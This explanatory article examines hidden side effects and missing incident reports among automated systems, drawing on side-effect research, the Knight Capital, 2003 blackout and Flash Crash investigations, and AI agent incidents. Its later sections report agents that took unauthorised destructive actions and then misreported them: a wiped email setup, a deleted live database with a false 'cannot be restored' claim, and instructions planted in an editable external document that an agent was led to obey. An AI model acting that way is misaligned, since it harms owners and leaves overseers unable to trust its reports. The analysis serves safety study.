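# Hidden Side Effects and Incident Reports Among Interacting Automated Systems

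## What is a hidden side effect, and how does it mislead other systems?

A side effect is a change that a system causes outside its assigned task. It is hidden when a person or automated system that relies on the thing changed has no information about the change. An automated system is one that acts without a person approving each step, such as a trading program, power-grid software or an AI agent. These systems often work from each other's results. For example, one system may write a record that a second system reads and acts on an hour later. If a side effect makes the record wrong in between and no one reports it, the second system can do its own job correctly and still produce a wrong result.

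### Agents, tools and shared state

An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that acts through tools as well as producing text. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give a browser, a coding environment and a bank account as examples of tools. Ordinary code, called scaffolding, passes the model's output to the tool and the tool's response back to the model. The model's information about what its action did therefore comes mostly from that response, which can be incomplete. Ezell and colleagues list poor visibility into tools among the conditions that lead to harm, since an agent may run a program and see only some of its logs. They also mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer whose unintended changes left the machine unusable.

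Shared state is anything that more than one system reads or writes, such as a database table, a file or a job queue. Two agents can depend on each other through shared state without exchanging messages. An upstream system is one whose actions or outputs other systems rely on, and the systems that rely on it are downstream. A downstream system can learn what happened from the shared state or from the upstream system's self-report, which is its own account of what it did. A system's observability is how much an outsider can work out about its actual state and actions from the signals it gives off, such as logs, error messages and row counts.

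### Two conditions, and an example with numbers

A side effect is hidden from a party when it changes something that party relies on and the party's information does not show the change. This definition does not depend on intent. The downstream system is in the same position whether an agent conceals damage, leaves it out of a summary or never notices it, though the reason the damage went unreported matters a good deal for fixing the problem.

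An invented company has a customer table with 10,000 rows, one for each of its 9,400 live customers plus 600 duplicates. Each customer owes $100 at renewal. An operator tells agent A to remove the duplicates. A's matching rule is too loose because it treats two people with the same surname and postcode as one, so A deletes the 600 duplicates and also the only rows for 400 live customers. Agent B then computes renewals from the table. "Belief" here means only the information B acts on.

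| Step | What is true | What A reports | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the task | 10,000 rows, 9,400 customers, each with at least one row | Nothing yet | Every customer has a row (true) |
| 2. A deletes 1,000 rows | 9,000 rows, 9,400 customers, 400 of them with no row | Nothing yet | Every customer has a row (now false) |
| 3. A finishes | The same as at step 2 | "Duplicates removed" | Every customer has exactly one row, so there are 9,000 customers (false) |
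| 4. B computes renewals | $940,000 is due | Nothing further | $900,000 is due (false) |

Everything in A's report is true, since the duplicates are gone, and B's arithmetic is correct. But the total is still $40,000 short, and 400 customers will get no renewal notice. B's belief became false at step 2, before any message reached B and without any change inside it.

A more exact report could have revealed the extra deletions. If A had reported "600 duplicates removed" and B had known the old row count, B could have subtracted 600 from 10,000, expected 9,400 rows and found 9,000. But if A had mistaken all 1,000 deleted rows for duplicates, it would have reported 1,000, and B would have found the 9,000 rows it expected.

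The same table shows how a hidden side effect differs from an ordinary error. If A had left 50 duplicates in place, that would be an ordinary error, and anyone could find it by searching for duplicates. That search would not reveal the 400 deletions, because the task is complete. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, observe that side effects which don't interfere with the assigned task are typically the ones that are hard to identify when designing a system.

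Suppose A deletes the 400 live rows but sends B the customer numbers. The damage is the same, but B can see the side effect and hold back those renewals until someone restores the rows. Or suppose A deletes nothing and reports "duplicates removed". B now has a false belief, but the table is unchanged, and one query for duplicates would correct the error. After a hidden side effect, the same query would reinforce B's mistake, because B would find 9,000 rows and no duplicates.

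Whether a side effect is hidden depends on who is looking. An operator who reads the database log may see 1,000 deletions and grow suspicious, while B, which reads only the table, goes on billing. Alternatively, B may have yesterday's copy of the table and detect that 400 customers are missing, while the operator has seen only A's two-word report. A side effect may also be hidden from the agent that caused it. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by, among other properties, whether the agent can observe them fully, partly or not at all, and they add that observing an effect differs from recognising it as unwanted. A robot may register the scratch it left on a wall but have no information that people mind scratches. Similarly, A has a full record of its 1,000 deletions but no information that 400 of them were wrong.

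### When a side effect becomes an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has supplied the most widely discussed vocabulary for AI harm. Writing for it, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which someone or something comes to harm, directly or indirectly, because of how people developed or used one or more AI systems or because a system malfunctioned. The harm may be

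- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

Some of their clarifications matter for systems that depend on each other. Incidents can arise from the interaction of two or more AI systems, including agents, and financial harm counts as harm to property. The definitions include the phrase "series of events" because small incidents can add up to a serious one. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the definitions in a reporting scheme. By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for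 Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and it reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

Under the OECD's definitions, the deletion from the customer table becomes an incident once the company loses money on the missing renewals. If someone restores the 400 rows from a backup before B runs, it was a near miss. The period in between is less clear, since one could argue that losing the records already harms property. Nobody can report an incident or a near miss while the deletion stays hidden. The delay can also make the deletion permanent, because it is reversible only while the backup exists. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short explanation of the definitions, includes reversibility among the dimensions of harm.

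### From the broken vase to the false belief

Research on side effects began with physical damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, illustrated the problem with a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also contains furniture, wiring and people, and no one can list everything the robot might harm. The paper therefore proposed penalising change in general, or limiting the robot's total impact. One version of the penalty compares the future under the robot's plan with the future if it stood still. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test environment modelled on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so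 a careless push can be permanent.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a reason why side effects matter at all: someone may want to do something else in the same place afterwards. Among their examples is an agent that removes a computer virus and should not delete files needlessly along the way. In their method the agent receives, at the end of its task, an extra reward

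$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

where $s$ is the state in which the agent leaves the environment, $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task will be task $i$, $V_i^*(s)$ is the value that the best possible policy for task $i$ could obtain starting from $s$, and $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count. Breaking the vase lowers $V_i^*$ for every future task that needs a vase. (Taken alone, this reward also tempts the agent to interfere with others, for instance by taking food from a person who is about to eat it, so the full method compares the agent with a baseline that does nothing.)

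The term $V_i^*$ rests on an unstated assumption that the best possible policy, in this setting, can see the whole state. Suppose agent A had moved the 400 live rows into another table instead of deleting them. An agent that knew about the move could fetch them in one extra step, so $V_i^*$ would hardly fall and A would receive almost no penalty. But B, which does not know about the move, would still compute $900,000.

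Krakovna and colleagues also describe a case of delayed damage. An agent leaves a house to go to the shop without closing the door, and the wind then knocks over a vase inside. If the agent had reported no damage as it left, the report would have been accurate at the time but wrong once the vase fell.

Two papers then focused on effects on other agents. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, rewarded an agent partly for the future return that others in the environment could expect. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, defined negative side effects by what they do to other agents' agency. Both papers still dealt with physical changes. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith extended the idea to beliefs in a workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), and restated it in *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023).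 In the later paper, they call a change to what some agent, human or machine, knows or believes an epistemic effect. It is an epistemic side effect if the objective of the system that caused it did not specify it.

They require knowledge to be true, so an agent can lose knowledge without changing its beliefs. For example, someone eats the cake in the fridge, and a housemate still expects to have it after dinner. B is in this situation at step 2 of the table. They think an AI system can create false beliefs in three ways: by covertly changing the world, by giving direct misinformation, and by acting in ways that lead onlookers to the wrong conclusion. A system can also create plain ignorance, for example by moving things to places no one knows about. A hidden side effect is one common cause of epistemic side effects, but misinformation can produce the same kind of false belief without changing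 the world.

Klassen and colleagues argue that epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones and harder to avoid, because beliefs are largely unobservable, whereas anyone in the room can see a broken vase. This is somewhat less true of software, since an engineer can often read a program's stored data. But agent A usually cannot read what B has stored, and may not know that B exists, so the argument still applies to A.

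### What the kitchen experiments achieved

Klassen and colleagues extended the method of *Be Considerate* to a case where a robot acts first and a human acts afterwards with only a partial view. During the task the robot collects its usual reward $r$, weighted by $\alpha_1$. When the task ends it also receives

$$\gamma \cdot \alpha_2 \cdot \mathbb{E}_{V \sim P}\,[V(h, s)]$$

Here $s$ is the final state and $h$ is everything the human has observed so far. $V(h,s)$ is the return the human can expect from that state given those observations, and $P$ is the robot's probability distribution over what the human might be trying to do. The discount factor $\gamma$ and the weight $\alpha_2$ set the size of the bonus. The new variable, $h$, accounts for where the human thinks things are, which affects the expected return only when the human has a partial view.

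The experiments took place in a simulated kitchen where each action deducts one point. Utensils start in the corner cupboard and dishes in the right-hand one. The human cannot see into closed cupboards and does not watch the robot cook. With its reward unmodified, the robot put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest, and a human who wanted dishes lost 7 points searching. A human who habitually checked only one cupboard never finished. A second version took the human's return into account but assumed the human could see everything. It put everything in the right-hand cupboard, and a human who wanted utensils lost 1 point. Under the full method, the robot lost 4 points returning each item to its original place, and the human lost none. This worked even for the human who checked only one cupboard, whom the robot had not anticipated.

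In two further tests, only the full method protected the human. In one, a robot that took the short route knocked down a "Wet Floor" sign, and the human slipped and lost 10 points. The robot lost 2 points if it walked round the sign instead. In the other, the robot left a cupboard open with food inside. The human saw the food but could not see that it had expired, so they went to eat it, fell sick and lost 8 points. The human was right that the cupboard contained food, but came to harm because that was only part of what they needed to know. "Duplicates removed" misleads in the same way, by being true but incomplete.

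These demonstrations are tiny. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, every action had a predictable outcome, and the experiments needed very little computing power. The results show that the reward moves behavior in the intended direction, but they give no reason yet to think that it would scale.

The method has other limits that matter for agents and databases. The robot needs the distribution $P$, and Klassen and colleagues call finding it an important challenge. One of their suggestions is to infer people's goals from their behaviour, but when unknown programs read a table at unknown times, an agent doesn't even know which parties to model. The method also penalizes causing a false belief only if doing so lowers someone's expected return. Finally, the robot sees everything, including the consequences of its own actions, whereas Agent A did not.

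These experiments tested avoiding a change as a remedy for hidden side effects, but not reporting the change. The kitchen robot can move, open, close, pick up, put down and cook, but it cannot speak. It lost 4 points by putting the dishes back, when a note reading "dishes are in the corner cupboard" might have worked nearly as well for a smaller penalty.

Later work has mostly studied physical side effects. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a side-effect penalty with a simple form of perspective-taking. They trained an agent to smash a vat when a person was trapped inside and otherwise to leave vats alone where it could. The trapped person in their grid never moves, so that person's beliefs have no effect on the outcome.

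### Side effects that no single agent causes

In all the cases so far one system did the damage. A joint side effect arises only from the combined actions of agents that are harmless alone. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use the example of warehouse robots that carry large shelves. One robot in a narrow corridor is no trouble. Several at once block the corridor for the people who work there, and since each robot's model covers only its own task, none of them has any information about the blockage. (Their paper is mainly about dividing the blame among the robots afterwards, which is a problem of tracing.)

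Suppose a company stores each customer record in both a main table and an archive. One agent is instructed to delete records from the main table if they are also in the archive, and another is instructed to delete records from the archive if they are also in the main table. Either agent running alone would leave one copy of each record. But if both agents check for a record before either deletes it, both copies are deleted. Each agent can then truthfully and fully report that it removed a redundant copy, and a reader would have to compare the two reports to discover that the record is gone.

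## What did earlier automated systems show about missing reports?

Trading firms and power companies encountered hidden side effects long before language models had access to databases. Their failures are better documented than most failures involving AI agents, because regulators could demand the logs and interview the staff. Three investigations show in detail which piece of information went missing and which system kept running without it.

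### Knight Capital and the missing share count

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

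The software, a router named SMARS, took in a customer's order (the parent order) and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent, so it needed a running count of the shares traded. One of its functions, Power Peg, once kept such a count and stopped when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on Power Peg could send orders but had no working count to make it stop.

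In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading program for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote router code to replace Power Peg, and the new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had formerly switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

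On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached the router, SMARS. The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

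At Knight, Power Peg lacked feedback about its own actions and traded as if none of its parent orders had been filled. In the invented customer table, by contrast, agent A's deletions misled a second agent. Power Peg's trades also affected other people. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%, and other investors bought and sold at those prices.

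Knight did have warnings that morning. Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Orders for pre-market trading triggered the emails. These orders were separate from the 212 that did the damage, but the same faulty installation caused both problems. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording can't have helped, since it suggests that an obsolete function was safely turned off.

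After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or generate alerts, and it lagged at high volume. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. They then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too.

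The SEC pointed to several inexpensive checks that Knight lacked. One was to compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. This check didn't depend on a count from SMARS, so it would have worked even with Power Peg's count missing. The SEC also thought that a second review of the installation, or a monitoring procedure that included the 97 emails, could have prevented the event.

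It is harder to say that regulation helped. Before the failure, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

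In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight. Knight also had to pay an independent consultant to review its software development, risk controls and incident response procedures. The case shows that a written duty and an internal review can both be in place while the relevant check is missing, but one settled case doesn't show whether other brokers improved their controls.

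### The 2003 blackout and the silent alarm

A few minutes after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a power failure began spreading across eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated in its *Interim Report* (2003) that the affected area had about 50 million people and lost 61,800 megawatts of load. Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

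Grid operators cannot watch thousands of kilometres of line directly, so they depend on alarm software to alert them when a line disconnects or a voltage leaves its normal range. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stalled more than an hour before the blackout began, and the operators received no notice. An alarm screen shows nothing new both when the grid is healthy and when the software has failed, and the operators assumed that the grid was healthy.

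FirstEnergy's computer staff learned that something was wrong when the servers that ran the alarm software later failed too. They restarted the servers but did not check with the control room that alarms were working again. Meanwhile, high-voltage lines in FirstEnergy's area sagged into trees and disconnected, one after another. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, making the next loss more likely. Operators at a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and gave that more weight than the call.

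The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional coordinator, was meant to provide a second check from outside the company. It monitored the grid in FirstEnergy's area and could warn the utility of trouble. MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from the grid with a list of which lines are in service to estimate the condition of the whole network. Engineers use the result to calculate what would happen if another line failed.

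A wrong entry in the list can make the whole calculation unusable. Suppose two identical lines share a flow of 1,000 megawatts. If both are in service, each should carry 500. If one is out but the list still shows it in service, the meters read 1,000 and 0, and the program cannot make the measurements fit the model.

MISO ran into this problem twice that day. The first time, the status of a disconnected line had not reached the model automatically, and an analyst corrected it by hand. He had switched off the program's automatic schedule while he worked and forgot to switch it back on. When his colleagues discovered this and restarted the schedule, the program failed again because the model did not include the outage of another line, which a neighbouring coordinator monitored. MISO did not have the program fully working again until just before the blackout began.

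The two gaps reinforced each other. FirstEnergy's operators did not know that they were losing lines, so they did not warn MISO or their neighbours. MISO had no usable calculation, so it could not tell FirstEnergy how close the grid was to failing. Either organisation might have caught the other's mistake on an ordinary day. The general mechanism is a monitor that fails silently, so that people who depend on it read the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety. (Engineers who run large cloud services have a related term, gray failure, for faults that a system's users experience but its monitors miss.)

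A fairly simple remedy for this kind of silent failure is a second program that watches the alarm software and raises its own warning if the first one stops. The Task Force more broadly recommended making reliability standards mandatory and enforceable, as ACHR News reported in *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). It also recommended strengthening the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the standards, and funding it independently of the companies it oversaw. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005. A later NERC standard, TOP-010-1, addressed FirstEnergy's problem directly by requiring a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm processor fails.

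Such a monitor would probably have helped FirstEnergy, whose operators lost a long stretch of time in which they could have acted. It is much harder to establish whether the standards as a whole have prevented blackouts. Blackouts of this size are rare, so even many years without one would prove little. The Task Force also asked for better training and certification of operators, and any improvement could have come from that.

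### The Flash Crash and misleading volume

Knight's router lacked a true count, and FirstEnergy's operators lacked an alarm. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a trading program received an accurate number and drew the wrong conclusion from it. US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in a matter of minutes that afternoon and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published their account as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). (A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the executive summary.)

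A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Selling that many at once pushes the price down, so large sellers usually spread their orders out. The fund's program spread its orders by aiming to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

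High volume normally suggests many buyers, but it can also come from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Suppose the program sells 1,800 contracts in a minute, and fast traders buy them and resell them to one another five times. The reselling adds 9,000 contracts to the volume. Under the 9% rule, the program would sell another 810 in response, even though no one who wants to keep the contracts has appeared.

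The staff's timeline has the same pattern. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold a large position for long.

| Time (Eastern) | The selling program | Other traders | E-Mini price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | Starts selling | High-frequency traders and others buy | Already down on the day |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Sells faster as volume rises | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and trade nearly 140,000 in all | Falls about 3% |
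| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Still selling | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell | Falls a further 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Trading pauses for five seconds | Trading pauses for five seconds | Steadies when trading resumes |
| Until about 2:51 | Goes on selling | Buyers return | Rises rapidly |

The third row shows how misleading volume could be. A 9% rule applied to 27,000 contracts allows the sale of about 2,400 more, but the traders behind that volume had added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for the program on 6 May.

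In the third mechanism, one system treats another's activity as information. None of the programs sent a false message, and the volume figure was correct. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange published the price and quantity of each trade but not the traders' identities, so an outside program could not tell a few firms trading with one another from a crowd of new buyers.

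The damage then spread to individual shares, partly because no one could explain the falling prices. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had systems that paused automatically after large price moves, and their staff had to decide whether to resume. Some wondered whether faulty data had produced the prices, and some feared a cataclysmic event they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market, leaving only placeholder quotes in some shares, so trades went through at a penny or at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level.

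### Did the selling program cause the crash?

The staff of the two regulators treated the selling program as the trigger, though the commissions took no position on the findings. Simple arithmetic gives this view some support. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same period, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts, net, than investors adding to theirs bought. If everyone else had behaved the same way without the program, that gap would not have existed.

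But others would probably have behaved differently, and other figures suggest the program mattered less. Investors who were reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, and more than half of that selling came from outside the program. The market was also already fragile, as standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

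The timing of the recovery also fits poorly with the simplest version of the official account. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and finished at about 2:51, it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes while the price was rising, a faster pace than during the fall. Heavy selling by the program was evidently not enough by itself to push the price down once buyers had returned.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the role of high-frequency traders in the crash, using records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade. In a 2014 version of the paper, they found that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling aggressively when few buyers were left. The later journal version of *The Flash Crash* puts more weight on the finding that the traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. The two findings are compatible, since a strategy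 that does little harm in a calm market can be harmful when there are few buyers.

The regulators' staff based part of their narrative on the first draft of this research, so it is not fully independent support for the official account. The trading records are also confidential, and Kirilenko and colleagues thought it unlikely that other researchers could ever validate the results.

Others disagree about what the selling program did. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market data firm Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately against existing offers to buy. If so, its orders waited for buyers and put less direct pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen found instead that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately. They also suggested that the usual link between the prices of the E-Mini and a fund tracking the same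 index may have broken down.

In 2015 US authorities pointed to another possible contributor when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large E-Mini sell orders that he intended to cancel. Traders who place such orders deliberately exploit the third mechanism, because other programs treat the orders as evidence that someone wants to sell.

It is reasonably clear that the program's pace depended on volume and that rapid trading between other programs raised the volume. How much of the price fall resulted from this is still unsettled.

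### Trading pauses and the Consolidated Audit Trail

One of regulators' two responses to the Flash Crash was to pause trading briefly when prices move too far. Within weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges on such limits for individual shares. The five-second pause in the E-Mini is the most direct evidence from the three cases that a safeguard worked, since prices stopped falling when trading resumed. But this is a single episode, and low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended using such pauses more widely because pauses give slower traders time to respond. A pause can also help when reports are missing, because nobody needs to know the cause of the trouble for it to work.

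The other response was to improve the record. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database that follows each order for a US share or listed option across all markets, from when a customer places it through any routing, change, cancellation or execution. It is in effect a trace, a linked record of one task's steps across several systems. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in July 2012 and approved the detailed plan in November 2016, according to an official notice that Bureauify reproduces. In *SEC Implements Cost-Savings Plan for CAT System*, Grygo attributes the demand for the database to the Flash Crash.

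The audit trail would help investigators more than it would help a trading program during a crash. Firms submit their records to regulators after the event, so the database cannot correct false information in another system while it is trading. The audit trail covers shares and options, so it also leaves out E-Mini futures, the market where the Flash Crash began. The CFTC already received detailed records of E-Mini trades from the exchange, which allowed Kirilenko and colleagues to do their study.

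The cost of the database has become a serious problem. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding model, mainly because the agency had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, as FindKnowDo reported in *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC approved a temporary replacement in March 2026. That month it also shortened the time the database must keep data and cut some processing and reporting requirements. The expected saving is $50 million to $70 million a year, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC is also considering whether to fund and run the database itself, but this is not expected before late 2027, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*.

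These decisions show what the audit trail costs, but there is little public evidence about its benefits. A fair test would compare how long regulators took to reconstruct similar market disruptions with and without it, and how often those reconstructions led to repairs. Without such a comparison, the case for the audit trail rests on the plausible idea that investigators work faster when they don't have to assemble many firms' records by hand.

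## What have AI agents done that went unreported?

Few failures of AI agents have had an official investigation like the one into Knight Capital. Most of what is known comes from researchers who set out to make agents fail, from a customer who posted screenshots, and from companies that investigated their own models.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and command-line access, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory and scheduled tasks. Each agent had an owner with administrative control over it. The other researchers could message it but had no authority over its machine. The agents could use their tools without restriction and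 rewrite the files that held their own instructions. In their security advice, OpenClaw's makers warn against exposing an agent to several users like this.

Shapira and colleagues designed the study to find failures, not to measure how often they happen. One example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They did not write up every failed attack, and one attack worked only after several researchers had tried it and failed. The number of attempts behind their eleven main cases is therefore unknown.

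An agent named Ash produced the clearest false report. A researcher who was not its owner had given it a made-up password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account. After she confirmed, Ash wiped its email set-up and reported that the reset was complete and the secret deleted. But it had erased only the software and settings on its own machine, and its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. He had not known about the reset or agreed to it, and he had to reinstall the email system by hand, which had been slow work the first time.

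The false claim then spread. A day later the owner asked Ash to post a summary of its previous day, and Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that included the line "Nuclear options work". The day after that, acquaintances outside the laboratory told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for accessing and deleting confidential information without authorization. That agent presumably relied on Ash's post, but the deletion never took place.

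In another test, a researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post and demanded that it delete what it had stored about him. Ash removed the names from its memory files and told him "the record is gone". The names were still in the text of the current conversation, which the model reads each time it replies. A second researcher caught the inconsistency because Ash had acknowledged in a separate private chat that it knew the first one. Ash accurately explained the difference between stored memory and the current session, but by then the explanation looked evasive.

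In both cases, the same information existed in two places, and Ash changed one but reported as if it had changed both. A third agent, Jarvis, gave an incomplete report. When a researcher asked for everything from a 12-hour period, it listed six email conversations, then 18 when he asked it to check.

### True reports that left something out

Other agents did what they reported but did not mention the side effects. A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such requests, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later. It had mentioned neither problem when it reported success, and it left the first two programs running. The report went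 to the researcher, although the programs ran on the owner's server.

Two agents named Doug and Mira created a similar burden when a researcher asked them to remember all their conversations with her. Each started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. The owner received no notice that the load was growing. He saw it only because he was monitoring storage for the test, which most owners would have no reason to do.

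Missing information can also make people suspect damage that isn't there. Before the planned tests of endless loops, an owner saw two agents replying to each other, assumed it was a runaway exchange, and shut one of them down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages.

In one case the agent itself received an uninformative error report. The agent, Quinn, used a model hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its replies on subjects such as the jailing of a Hong Kong newspaper owner kept breaking off with the message "An unknown error occurred". When a researcher asked for help finding the error, Quinn started its previous answer again. Shapira and colleagues infer from which prompts failed that the provider's handling of politically sensitive topics caused the interruptions. This is plausible, but neither Quinn nor the researcher could have learned it from the error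 message.

### An unsafe practice and a warning, passed between agents

A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The document was on an outside website where the researcher could keep editing it. Ash later followed instructions he had added, for example by removing people from the server and trying to talk other agents into shutting down. At first it refused about half the time, and he reworded the instructions until it complied.

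Nobody had told Ash to share the constitution, but when other agents asked about it, Ash gave them the link and explained its purpose. Any agent that adopted the rules would then depend on a text that an outsider could change at any time without notice. Shapira and colleagues describe harmful acts only by Ash in this case, so their evidence shows that a dangerous dependence can pass between agents, but not yet that harm follows when it does.

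One agent also warned another. A different researcher had separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file; Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded both to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and flagged the request as probable manipulation. Mira then announced that it would stop complying with such requests. Doug's warning looks like the kind of incident report that agents should send each other, but the researchers could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it might not last beyond that conversation.

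The raw chat logs are public, so these cases are easier to check than most. However, the researchers often provoked the failures they described, and much of the pressure they applied was stronger than an ordinary user would bother with.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no more changes. By his account, which he posted online with screenshots, it then deleted the live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

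The agent soon admitted to the deletion when Lemkin questioned it, but told him that the data could not be restored. He tried the restore function anyway and it worked. This false claim could have done more harm than the agent's initial silence. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have treated a recoverable loss as permanent and perhaps built over the old data. He also complained that the agent had earlier filled a database with invented people and misreported the results of software tests.

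Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. The rest of the account comes largely from Lemkin's posts. The screenshots include the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but a model asked for an explanation generates one the same way it generates any other text, so this is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

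### The attack on Hugging Face

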